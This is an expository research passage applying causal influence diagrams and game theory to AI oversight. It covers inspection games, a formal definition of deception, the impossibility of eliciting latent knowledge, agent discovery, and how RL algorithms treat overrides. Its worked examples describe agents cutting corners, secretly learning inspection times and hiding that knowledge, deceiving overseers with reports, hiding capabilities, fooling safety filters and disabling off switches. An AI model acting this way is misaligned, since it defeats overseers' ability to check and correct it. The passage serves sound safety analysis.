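Suppose an agent can comply with its instructions or cut corners, and an overseer can inspect the work or not. Neither sees the other's choice first. Inspecting costs the overseer 1 and catches any shortcut in time to prevent damage, while a missed shortcut costs 4. Each cell gives the agent's utility and then the overseer's:

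| | Overseer inspects | Overseer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Agent cuts corners | −2, −1 | 3, −4 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the agent always complies, the overseer saves money by not inspecting. The agent then does better by cutting corners, but that makes inspection worthwhile, and inspection makes compliance worthwhile again.

In equilibrium, both choose at random. If the overseer inspects with probability q, the agent's expected payoff from cutting corners is 3(1 − q) − 2q = 3 − 5q. When q is 0.4, this equals the 1 it gets for complying. If the agent cuts corners with probability p, the overseer loses 4p on average by not inspecting. When p is 0.25, this equals what it loses by inspecting.

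If the designers raise the penalty so that an agent caught cutting corners gets −7, an analyst who drew the overseer as a chance node with a 40% inspection rate would calculate that cutting corners is now worth −1 and predict full compliance. But an overseer who adapts needs to inspect only 20% of the time to make the agent indifferent, and the agent still cuts corners 25% of the time. That rate depends on the overseer's payoffs, so the designers could lower it by making inspection less burdensome. If each inspection reduced the overseer's payoff by 0.4, the rate would fall to 10%.

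The single-agent tests can also miss influence that works through policies. No path leads from the agent's action to the inspection, so the test for instrumental control incentives detects none. Yet the overseer would inspect less often if it knew that the agent complied more often. Hammond and colleagues leave extending these incentive concepts to several agents for future work. An analyst can fix the overseer's policy and apply the single-agent tests, but the results hold only while the overseer keeps that policy.

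### Working out which decision to solve first

Koller and Milch call one decision rule *strategically relevant* to another if changing it can change which choices are best under the other. To test whether the rule for decision D′ is relevant to the rule for decision D:

1. Add a node for the rule at D′, with an arrow to D′.
2. Check whether this node is d-connected to a utility node that lies downstream of D and belongs to the agent deciding at D, given D and what that agent observes there.

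In the inspection game, each rule is relevant to the other, so the analyst has to solve for both together.

Suppose instead that the overseer reads a tamper-proof log of the agent's action before deciding whether to inspect. This adds an information link from the action to the overseer's decision. Once the overseer has read the log, they would learn nothing more from the agent's policy, so it is no longer relevant to their choice. They inspect if the agent took a shortcut, because this gives them a utility of −1 instead of −4, and otherwise they don't inspect. The agent foresees this and complies, so the overseer's utility rises from −1 to 0.

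The overseer's decision in this version belongs to a *subgame*, a part of the game that an analyst can solve independently of the rest. Subgames help identify empty threats. Suppose an agent threatens to delete its work if anyone inspects it, even though this would hurt the agent too. If the overseer believes the threat and never inspects, the agent never has to carry it out, so their policies can form a Nash equilibrium. But in the subgame that follows an inspection, the agent would do better to keep the work. A *subgame perfect* equilibrium rules out the threat because it requires the policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that can arise.

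Hammond and colleagues show that influence diagrams often contain more subgames than the game trees economists usually draw. In their example, a firm decides whether to hire an applicant without knowing whether they are hard-working. If the firm cares only about the applicant's degree, which it can see, the hidden trait is irrelevant to its choice. The diagram represents this with a missing arrow, but the tree has no separate subgame for the firm's decision.

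### Announced and surprise inspections

If management orders constant inspection, the effect depends on whether the agent learns of the order before it chooses its policy.

| | How often the agent cuts corners | Agent's utility | Overseer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equilibrium | 25% | 1 | −1 |
| Constant inspection, announced beforehand | 0% | 1 | −1 |
| Constant inspection, imposed after policies are fixed | 25% | 0.25 | −1 |

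Announcing the order is a *pre-policy* intervention, which replaces the overseer's decision rule and lets the agent choose its best response to the new one. If the order is imposed after the agent has chosen its policy, it is a *post-policy* intervention, which sets the inspection itself and leaves the agent's policy unchanged. Hammond and colleagues represent both in one graph by giving each decision rule its own node, so that a pre-policy intervention sets the rule's node and a post-policy intervention sets the decision.

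Announced inspections show only how an agent behaves when it expects to be inspected, so a tester who wants to know how it behaves on an ordinary day needs to use surprise inspections.

The overseer also doesn't need to inspect constantly. If they announce an inspection rate slightly above 40%, the agent complies and the overseer pays little more than 0.4 on average. But the overseer must be able to commit to that rate. Once the agent is complying, the overseer would save money by skipping inspections, and an agent that expected this would go back to cutting corners.

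Rules announced in advance can also backfire. Hammond and colleagues modelled a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. This is a pre-policy intervention because insurers would know the rule before setting their prices. The regulator expected the price for renewing customers to fall, but in a simplified market with two firms, the rule raised it from £244 to £250 or £288, depending on the firm. Many customers would not switch, so the firms earned more by overcharging them than by competing for new ones. When the model also removed the cost of switching, the price fell to £224.

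Knowing more can hurt an agent in a game, which can't happen when it decides alone. Suppose an inspection lowers even a compliant agent's payoff by 0.5. In the new equilibrium, the overseer inspects about 44% of the time and the agent's expected payoff is about 0.78. If the agent gets advance notice of every inspection and the overseer knows this, the overseer always inspects, because the agent would otherwise cut corners whenever no inspection was coming. The agent then complies and gets only 0.5. But if the agent gets advance notice secretly and the overseer keeps inspecting 44% of the time, the agent's expected payoff rises to about 1.89. The agent therefore has a reason to find out about inspections and to hide that it knows.

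### Deceiving the overseer

An agent that cuts corners in the basic inspection game doesn't deceive anyone, because nothing it does reaches the overseer before they decide. Deception becomes possible once the overseer sees something the agent has chosen, such as a report. Ward and colleagues defined deception in structural causal games in 2023, and Sahbane and colleagues restate the definition, which depends only on behaviour:

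- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.
- An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to choose the alternative.
- S *deceives* T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S doesn't believe it.

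Sahbane and colleagues apply this to their game in which a weak defender bluffs an opponent who attacks only defenders who retreat. When a weak defender defends, the opponent does not attack. It would have done the same if it had seen that the defender was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The defender causes the opponent's decision intentionally, because it would retreat when weak if the opponent were certain not to attack.

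The defender also meets the last condition. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this definition it doesn't believe that it is strong. The condition requires only a lack of belief, so the definition also covers an agent that sends whatever message works, regardless of whether it is true.

The opponent keeps trusting the signal because most defenders are strong. An overseer in the inspection game has no such reason to trust a report that the agent loses nothing by making. If the agent always claims to have complied, an overseer who knows the agent's payoffs will ignore the claim and inspect 40% of the time as before, so the report influences no decision and deceives nobody. But an overseer who skips the inspection whenever the agent claims to have complied is deceived every time the agent cuts corners.

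Because belief is defined by behaviour, a false impression doesn't count as a belief if none of the overseer's decisions depends on it. If an agent misleads its overseer about something that doesn't yet affect any of their decisions, it hasn't deceived them by this definition.

### Reports that nobody can check

An overseer may hope to avoid the problem by training the agent to report honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether this can work for facts the developers can't observe, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. They use one causal influence diagram for the real environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable value according to the agent's model. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call can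 be honest without being truthful.

Developers can't usually observe an agent's beliefs, so they reward answers that an evaluator judges to be correct. This is reasonable because a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. But an *evaluation simulator*, which predicts what the evaluator will believe and gives that answer, can earn as much reward as an honest agent.

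Suppose an engineer trains an agent to say whether code is correct, and judges every training example accurately. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator give the same answers throughout training. If they later assess code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, the simulator calls it correct, while the honest agent calls it incorrect if it has found the flaw.

The impossibility theorem makes three assumptions:

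1. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and that guess is always right during training.
2. The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.
3. The training method is indifferent between agents that are *robustly capable* on the training distributions, meaning that they act optimally under each of them.

Training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, because both earn the maximum reward and nothing else in the training method favours the honest one.

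A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because an agent that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

The main theorem shows only that training *may* go wrong, not how likely that is. The result depends mostly on the third assumption. Real training methods may favour some capable agents over others, though a bias could favour the simulator as easily as the honest agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide feedback, which would let developers reward something other than the agent's answers. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand questions in the same way. Without that assumption, it would be harder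 even to define an honest answer.

The result means that an agent's good record on questions the overseer can check is weak evidence about its answers to questions the overseer can't check. Suppose the overseer in the inspection game trains an agent to report its own shortcuts, using jobs that inspectors can check completely. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator would give the same reports on these jobs, but on a job where an inspection would miss the shortcut, only the honest agent would report it. An overseer who at first thinks the two are equally likely should therefore still think so after 10,000 accurate reports on checkable jobs.

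Better tools can help by making more facts checkable. Friedl and colleagues compare this with the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers had only inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. However, they expect that some facts of interest will never be directly observable.

### When the agent misunderstands the test

The games so far assume that both sides know what game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption for multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs). In its example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human, who can see the true capabilities, gets 1 for deploying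 an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying the system.

The AI system wrongly thinks that this is a test for dangerous capabilities. It believes that the human sees only its report and gets 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities.

| | System's policy | Human's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the real game | Report honestly | Deploy if the report is true |
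| Equilibrium of the game the system believes in | Always report low capabilities | Deploy if the report says low |
| What may actually happen | Always report low capabilities | Deploy if the report is true |

A highly capable system hides its abilities, and the human, who can see them, refuses to deploy it. The system gets −1, but it would have received 1 if it had been honest. The policies in the last row aren't an equilibrium of either game, so an analyst who solved only one game would not predict them.

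An incomplete-information diagram represents this as a set of possible games, each paired with every agent's beliefs about which game is real. Because each game comes with its own beliefs, the model can represent what the system thinks the human thinks, and so on without end. Nash equilibria still exist, but Foxabbott and colleagues consider them unrealistic when beliefs conflict. They prefer to cut off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth, find the best responses at the deepest level, and use those to find the best responses at each level above.

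### Several equilibria and imperfect people

Even when every player understands the game, it may have more than one equilibrium. In the main hiring example from Hammond and colleagues, an applicant is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and the firm sees only whether they have a degree. Getting the job adds 5 to the applicant's payoff, and studying for a degree subtracts 1 if they are hard-working or 2 if they are lazy. In some equilibria, the applicant never studies and is always hired, so their average payoff is 5. In others, the applicant always studies because the firm would be less likely to hire them without a degree, and the average is 3.5. In a further equilibrium, a hard-working applicant studies only some of the time and a lazy one never does, and the average is 4.

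With a single agent, a full set of functions and probabilities determines the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. In a game, the same information may allow several answers because there can be more than one equilibrium, so Hammond and colleagues report the whole set of answers or ask what holds in every equilibrium. Someone assessing an oversight scheme would want to know the worst equilibrium as well as the most likely one, since the diagram gives no reason to expect a good one.

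Their framework also assumes that all agents know the game's probabilities and payoffs. This assumption matters in the inspection game. An agent that believes the inspection rate is 20% will always cut corners, because it expects to earn 2 by doing so, while one that believes the rate is 60% will always comply. The equilibrium rate of 25% appears only if the agent knows the inspection rate exactly, and even then the agent is indifferent between its options.

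Human error causes similar trouble. An analyst can include a known error rate in the payoffs. If inspections catch only 80% of shortcuts, the equilibrium inspection rate rises to 50% and the agent cuts corners about 31% of the time. If they catch fewer than 40%, the agent cuts corners even under constant inspection. An overseer who doesn't choose the best policy is harder to model. If the overseer inspects 35% of the time out of habit, when 40% would be needed, the agent always cuts corners and the overseer's average utility falls from −1 to −2.95.

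Structural causal games can represent people who settle for a nearly optimal policy, because the analyst can specify any rule for how each agent chooses. But the analyst has to know the rule, and tired or distracted overseers rarely follow a simple one. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, build limited memory and the effort of thinking into the causal model, so that an agent's lapses follow from its resources. Their framework covers only one agent so far. An analysis of oversight would need a version with several agents, which they leave to future work.

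## Checking the diagram by experiment

An analyst can easily misjudge whether to draw an overseer as a second agent, or which way an arrow should point. The mistake may not show up in records of past behaviour. Deleting an arrow from the recommender's diagram hid an incentive without changing any predicted clicks, and reversing an arrow can do the same.

Suppose an agent looks at a status light before deciding whether to continue or stop. The light is green half the time and red half the time, and the overseer's request always matches it ("continue" with green, "stop" with red). The agent earns 1 for continuing on green, 0 for stopping on red and −1 for anything else. In one diagram the request sets the light, while in the other the light changes by itself and the overseer issues the matching request.

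| | Request sets the light | Light sets the request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's best policy | Follow the light | Follow the light |
| Average utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average utility if the agent could set the request | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect on the agent if an engineer changes the request | It changes its decision | None |

Both diagrams predict the same frequencies whatever policy the agent follows. But the request has a response incentive and positive value of control only in the first, so an analyst who drew the second would wrongly conclude that the agent has no reason to respond to its overseer. An engineer could find out which diagram is right by changing the request by hand and watching the light. The example adapts a pair of diagrams from an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, in which Everitt and colleagues reverse one arrow.

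According to Carey and colleagues, Miller and colleagues argued in 2019 that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. Designers know some of the diagram's arrows because they built the agent and wrote its objective. They may be less sure about the people around it, or about which parts of a system make decisions.

### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter can test whether a system meets this definition. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

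The overseer in the inspection game also passes this test. If a missed shortcut reduced the overseer's utility by 0.5 instead of 4, the overseer would stop inspecting, because an inspection reduces that utility by 1.

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues proposed calling a system an agent if an objective function gives a compact description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this doesn't work for a system with a single yes-or-no choice, because its behaviour already has a very short description. The definition can also classify a rock as an agent, because it depends only on what the system actually does.

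### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if not.

Going right is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left is worth 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left.

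The causal influence diagram is a chain from the mouse's choice to its position to its utility. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a second node for each variable, representing the rule that determines it. Here, the three *mechanism* nodes are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. Each has an arrow to the variable it governs. The ice and the cheese also have arrows to the decision rule, because the mouse would choose differently if either changed.

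These last two arrows are the sign of an agent. Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. But the mouse's decision rule depends on mechanisms that operate only after it has chosen.

The graph must also separate what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. Kenton and colleagues do this by cutting links in the chain and checking whether the mouse still adapts:

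| Change | Condition | Mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves from mostly right to mostly left | None | Switches to left |
| The chance of slipping rises from 25% to 75% | None | Switches to left |
| The chance of slipping rises from 25% to 75% | The mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up | Stays the same |
| The cheese moves from mostly right to mostly left | The mouse lands on a random side whatever it chooses | Stays the same |

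In the third row, the mouse stops caring about the ice once where it goes no longer affects whether it gets cheese. So the mouse values its position only as a means of getting cheese. The fourth row confirms that the mouse responds to the cheese because of what its choice can achieve.

An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is *terminal* if the mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W when W no longer affects anything downstream, and stops responding when V no longer affects anything downstream. The arrow from the cheese to the decision rule is terminal, but the arrow from the ice is not.

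The mouse can adapt only if it learns about each change. One way to arrange this is to run many rounds on the board, so that it can learn from earlier ones. The experimenter changes a mechanism by altering every round, then waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese in a single round after the mouse has learned its rule, the mouse goes right as usual. Hammond and colleagues draw the same distinction between interventions before and after agents choose their policies.

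### From experiments to a diagram and back

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into three algorithms.

Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised graph from experiments. For each pair of nodes, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first node and checks whether the second changes. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow. It then tests which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

Algorithm 2 converts this graph into an influence diagram, which may have several agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the mouse's graph, the only terminal arrow runs from the cheese to the decision rule, so the choice is the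 decision and finding cheese is the utility.

Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction, starting from an influence diagram. It gives each variable a mechanism and draws an arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule whenever the mechanism is strategically relevant to that rule under Koller and Milch's test. The arrow is terminal if it comes from the mechanism for one of the agent's own utilities and there is a path from the decision to that utility that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities.

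The guarantees rest on five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, directed paths from its decisions to its own utilities link all of them into one group, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium after any change to the mechanisms, so they notice every change and respond optimally.
3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same order.
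4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

Under these assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers the true diagram (Theorem 1). To show that the procedure finds every decision, Kenton and colleagues have the experimenter set each variable between a decision and a utility to copy the one before it. The agent chooses 1, because that gives a utility of 1. If the experimenter inverts the last step, so that a decision of 0 gives a utility of 1, the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow.

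Theorem 2 states that converting an influence diagram into a mechanised graph and back returns the original diagram. Theorem 3 gives the same result starting from a mechanised graph, provided that every mechanism that responds to another has at least one incoming terminal arrow. Without this condition, the mechanised graph can contain information that the influence diagram cannot represent.

The results also assume that the model has exactly one solution after every intervention. A game with several equilibria can break this assumption, since the players might move from one equilibrium to another even if no mechanism outside their own policies has changed.

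Theorem 1 is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that any agents in the system already behave optimally, and proves that the right experiments would identify them. It doesn't establish what the procedure would find in a system that pursues its goals badly. According to *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, a summary of the 2023 journal version, the method also works only "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

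Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds every decision, though it may also mislabel other variables as decisions. One of these conditions is that the experimenter can make a change large enough to alter the agent's best policy. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right is still worth 0.55, so the mouse doesn't change its choice. An experimenter who tried only this change would miss the arrow.

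### Mistakes that the method can correct

The procedure helps even when an analyst only works through the experiments on paper, as Kenton and colleagues do. One of their examples is the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks, which keeps showing political posts if its click model learned from ordinary records. The mechanised graph reveals this problem, though the influence diagram doesn't. How people react to posts determines what the model predicts, so the mechanised graph has an arrow from the mechanism for people's later opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another from there to the recommender's decision rule.

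In the made-up click numbers, if political posts stopped agitating people, they would get 1 click instead of 5, and a click model trained on the new records would predict 1. The recommender would then switch to the apolitical post, which the model predicts will get 2 clicks. Its policy therefore adapts to how its posts influence people, and Kenton and colleagues count this as goal-directed influence.

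They conclude that this example casts doubt on the graphical tests, since two systems with the same influence diagram can try to influence different things. They recommend trusting the tests only when no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism. An analyst should therefore check that the rule for each chance or utility node would not change if another part of the system worked differently. A model trained on data from the system's own users will often fail this check.

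A second mistake comes from drawing only one of two agents. In *actor-critic* learning, a component called the critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and another called the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. In 2019, Paul Christiano questioned whether incentive analysis is reliable, because a reasonable-looking diagram of such a system treated only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the system appears to have no incentive to influence either, even though the system as a whole does influence both.

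The algorithms identify two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the reward and Y is that prediction, so it does best by predicting accurately. The single-agent tests don't apply to this diagram, but if the analyst merges the actor and critic into one agent, the tests show incentives to control both the state and the reward.

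Kenton and colleagues also correct a diagram from a 2021 paper by Langlois and Everitt, which shows agents whose actions a human can override. The original diagram has an information link from the override to the agent's policy node, which suggests that the agent sees each override before it acts. In the corrected version, the agent observes the state but not the override, and its decision affects the next state only through the action finally carried out, which the human may have changed. The rule for overriding is a mechanism with an arrow to the agent's decision rule.

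An agent can therefore adapt to a pattern of overrides without predicting any particular one. Suppose a shortcut gives the agent a reward of 10, or 0 if the human overrides it, and a longer route always gives 6. If the human overrides the shortcut 20% of the time, its average reward is 8, so the agent does best to take it. At 50%, the average falls to 5, and the longer route is better.

The method can also find that a system contains no agent. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, but none of their mechanisms responds to changes in another, Algorithm 2 returns an ordinary causal graph with no decisions or utilities.

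### When the labels come out wrong

The first assumption rules out some systems that matter for human control. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the human and the robot have the same utility. Algorithm 1 produces what Kenton and colleagues believe is the right mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to a single agent. An analyst who relied on the result would not distinguish the overseer from the system being overseen.

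The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose one agent's action affects only a second agent's utility, and the second agent's action affects the first agent's utility. The first agent might gain from a policy that changes the second agent's behavior, as when a reputation for retaliating keeps a rival away. But the first agent's action has no directed path to its own utility, so the algorithm labels that action and that utility as chance nodes.

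The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. In Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example, a blueprint determines how someone builds the thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the analyst includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility.

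In the off-switch example, the agent has an incentive to keep running because it is rewarded for finishing its job. An analyst who left the reward out of the diagram would wrongly conclude that the agent values running for its own sake. This mistake could lead to the wrong remedy, since the designers could remove that incentive by changing how they reward unfinished jobs.

### Training processes and frozen policies

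Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The heater's thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. A program that learns to go right on the icy board and then stops learning will still go right after the cheese moves, so it will find the cheese 30% of the time instead of 70%. Training it again would produce the opposite policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

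This limits what an experiment on a finished system can establish. In the off-switch example, an agent does best to disable the switch if the penalty for doing so is 0.1 and to leave it alone if the penalty is 0.5. A frozen policy trained with the lower penalty may keep disabling the switch after engineers raise the penalty. To test whether the penalty affects the policy that training produces, they would have to train a second system with the higher penalty and compare the two.

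In the comments on Kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He suggested reserving "proper agents" for systems that adapt by themselves, as people do when they move to a new environment.

### Models that adapt within a conversation

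A large language model may adapt while in use, even though its weights are usually fixed by then and it looks like a frozen policy. Its next action also depends on the text in its context, including the results of its earlier actions.

An appendix to *Discovering Agents* suggests how to treat this case, using the example of a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. The algorithm's policy in the second round depends on the option and reward in the first. If the analyst removes the first round's option and reward from the diagram, it has a direct arrow from the rule that produced that reward to the second round's policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a mechanised graph like the mouse's, in which the algorithm is an agent.

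An experimenter could run the same kind of test on a language model within one session. Suppose the model can choose between two search tools, one that finds the right file 80% of the time and one that finds it 20% of the time. Halfway through, the experimenter secretly swaps their success rates. If the model changes its preference after a few failures, its policy within the session responds to what its actions achieve.

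As a control, the experimenter can make both tools equally reliable and vary their shared success rate. The choice of tool then doesn't affect the chance of success, so if the model's preference between the tools still shifts with the rate, the shift must have another cause. The experimenter can also describe the swap in the prompt. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell people about such changes in ordinary language, and this is also true of a language model.

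A model that passes this test is an agent under the causal definition, for the length of the session and for that kind of change. It might fail to adapt to other changes, such as a new off switch. Within a session, it could also be adapting to something other than what its training rewarded, so the result doesn't show that the model shares the training process's objective.

Other definitions of agency are stricter. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require that a system's history, its adaptable repertoire of behaviour and its environment always influence both its actions and its goals. They concluded that language models at the time were not yet agents, but might become agents when combined with other components. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. It excludes thermostats but includes robotic grippers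 that adjust when one of them becomes less responsive. This graded view seems to suit language models better than a single yes-or-no answer, because a model may adapt readily to one change and not at all to another.

Agents that adapt within a session are also a problem for the method, because Algorithm 1 treats mechanisms as fixed while the experimenter observes the variables they govern. In *discovering agents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Roman Leventov objects that agents capable of reflection can change their policy in response to a single event, and that other agents may anticipate this. For a language model, that event could be one message from its overseer. To represent such changes, the graph would need arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms, which Kenton and colleagues' graphs don't allow.

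### What the experiments cost

The four comparisons in the mouse table require seven settings. For a system that adapts only through training, each setting requires a separate training run. The experimenter also has to wait until learning has settled and then observe many outcomes, though an exact measurement would require infinitely many.

Before Algorithm 1 can rule out an arrow between two variables, it has to try every combination of values for the other variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, that means 90 ordered pairs and 256 combinations for each, before adding the mechanisms. Kenton, who had not studied the question in detail, estimated that the computation grows with the square of the number of variables, which roughly accounts for the number of pairs but not the combinations. Faster methods exist for some kinds of graph, and an analyst can also merge variables. Kenton expects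 that merging them wouldn't usually hide an agent, but it could change the number of agents, as it does in the actor-critic example.

Some experiments are impossible. A company can change which posts people see, but it can't easily change how those posts affect their opinions, and it may have no right to try. Leventov argues that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and it can be observed only through the variable it governs, then the modeller has imagined it. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, since they advise analysts to include a variable only if it is clear how to measure and change both the variable and its mechanism. Their advice would exclude many of the human responses that an overseer needs to include in a diagram.

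The analyst also has to choose the variables and decide which are mechanisms before any experiment begins. Carey doubts that there is an objectively right way to divide up a physical system this way, and thinks the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt replied that a repeated game provides a natural division, as in the bandit example. He also said that an algorithm to list every agent in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet". He thinks the work is valuable mainly because the experiment could be run in principle, which gives the concepts a definite meaning.

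Later work has developed parts of the approach. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers interventions that only some of the agents can see, such as a change to the inspection rate that the overseer knows about and the agent doesn't. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call for researchers to study AI agents as behavioural scientists study other systems, by changing their surroundings and observing what they do. *ChemWorld* (2026) provides simulated chemistry laboratories in which a researcher can change a hidden law, without changing the rest of the world, and check whether an agent notices and adapts. Its creators don't use it to rank agents.

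Simulators make these experiments much easier to run, because the programmer controls every mechanism. In a simulated recommendation service, for example, the programmer can stop posts from changing users' tastes, retrain the click model and the recommender, and see whether the recommendations change. This tests the doubtful arrow in the predicted-clicks diagram without running the whole algorithm. But the result applies to real users only if simulated users respond to posts as real people do.

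## How training algorithms treat overrides and long-term influence

Two training algorithms can produce agents that treat an off switch in opposite ways, even with the same reward and simulator. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explain why by drawing the causal influence diagram that each algorithm in effect optimises. That diagram may differ from the world's true structure, just as a TI-ignoring agent's planning diagram omits a path that really exists.

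### When a human can replace the agent's action

An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent carries out whatever action its policy selects. Langlois and Everitt's *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. If nothing interferes, P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s). A human override, a faulty motor, or a filter that blocks dangerous commands changes P_A. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal workings before letting it act.

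An agent that loses reward when it is overridden might steer towards states where overrides are less likely, for example by hiding from its overseer or disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this behaviour an *adversarial state incentive*. An *adversarial policy incentive* is a tendency to learn a policy that avoids triggering the override, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. Saunders and colleagues encountered a problem of this kind in 2018, when an agent learned to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

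In the full diagram, the override rule P_A has arrows to every action and to the policy, the latter because training under a different rule may produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues later redrew this link to the policy as one between mechanisms. If an algorithm in effect optimises a diagram without the arrows from P_A to the actions, neither incentive can arise.

### What each update assumes

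*Black-box policy search* tries whole policies and favours those that earn the most total reward. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary and select policies, are one example. Any reward lost to overrides lowers the total, so the search optimises the full diagram and admits both incentives.

The other algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target made up of the reward R just received and an estimate for the next state S′, discounted by a factor γ:

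- Q-learning uses R + γ max_a Q(S′, a), which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next.
- Virtual SARSA uses R + γ Q(S′, A′), where A′ is an action sampled from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical SARSA uses the same formula, but A′ is the action the agent actually carries out, including any override.

As a made-up example of the difference, suppose an agent is walking towards a goal worth a reward of 10. Halfway there, a human switches it off with probability 0.5, and it then earns nothing. The agent can first press a button that disables the off switch. Pressing the button reduces its reward by 1, so this option is worth 9 under every method.

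| Algorithm | Value of walking on without pressing | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box search | 5 | Press the button |
| Empirical SARSA | 5 | Press the button |
| Virtual SARSA | 10 | Walk on |
| Q-learning | 10 | Walk on |

Q-learning arrives at 10 because it learns the value of "forward" only from times when the agent actually moves forward. When the human stops the agent, the algorithm updates its estimate for "stop" instead. It then values the halfway point by its best action, "forward", as if the human could not block that action. Virtual SARSA does much the same, because the agent's own policy selects "forward". Both algorithms therefore optimise a diagram with no arrows from the override rule to the actions.

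Empirical SARSA accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action. It can therefore produce an adversarial state incentive but not an adversarial policy incentive.

Virtual SARSA ignores overrides even though it is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns about the policy it is following. This is a counterexample to an earlier explanation from Leike and colleagues, whose experiments had suggested that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether it is on-policy or *off-policy* (learning about a different policy).

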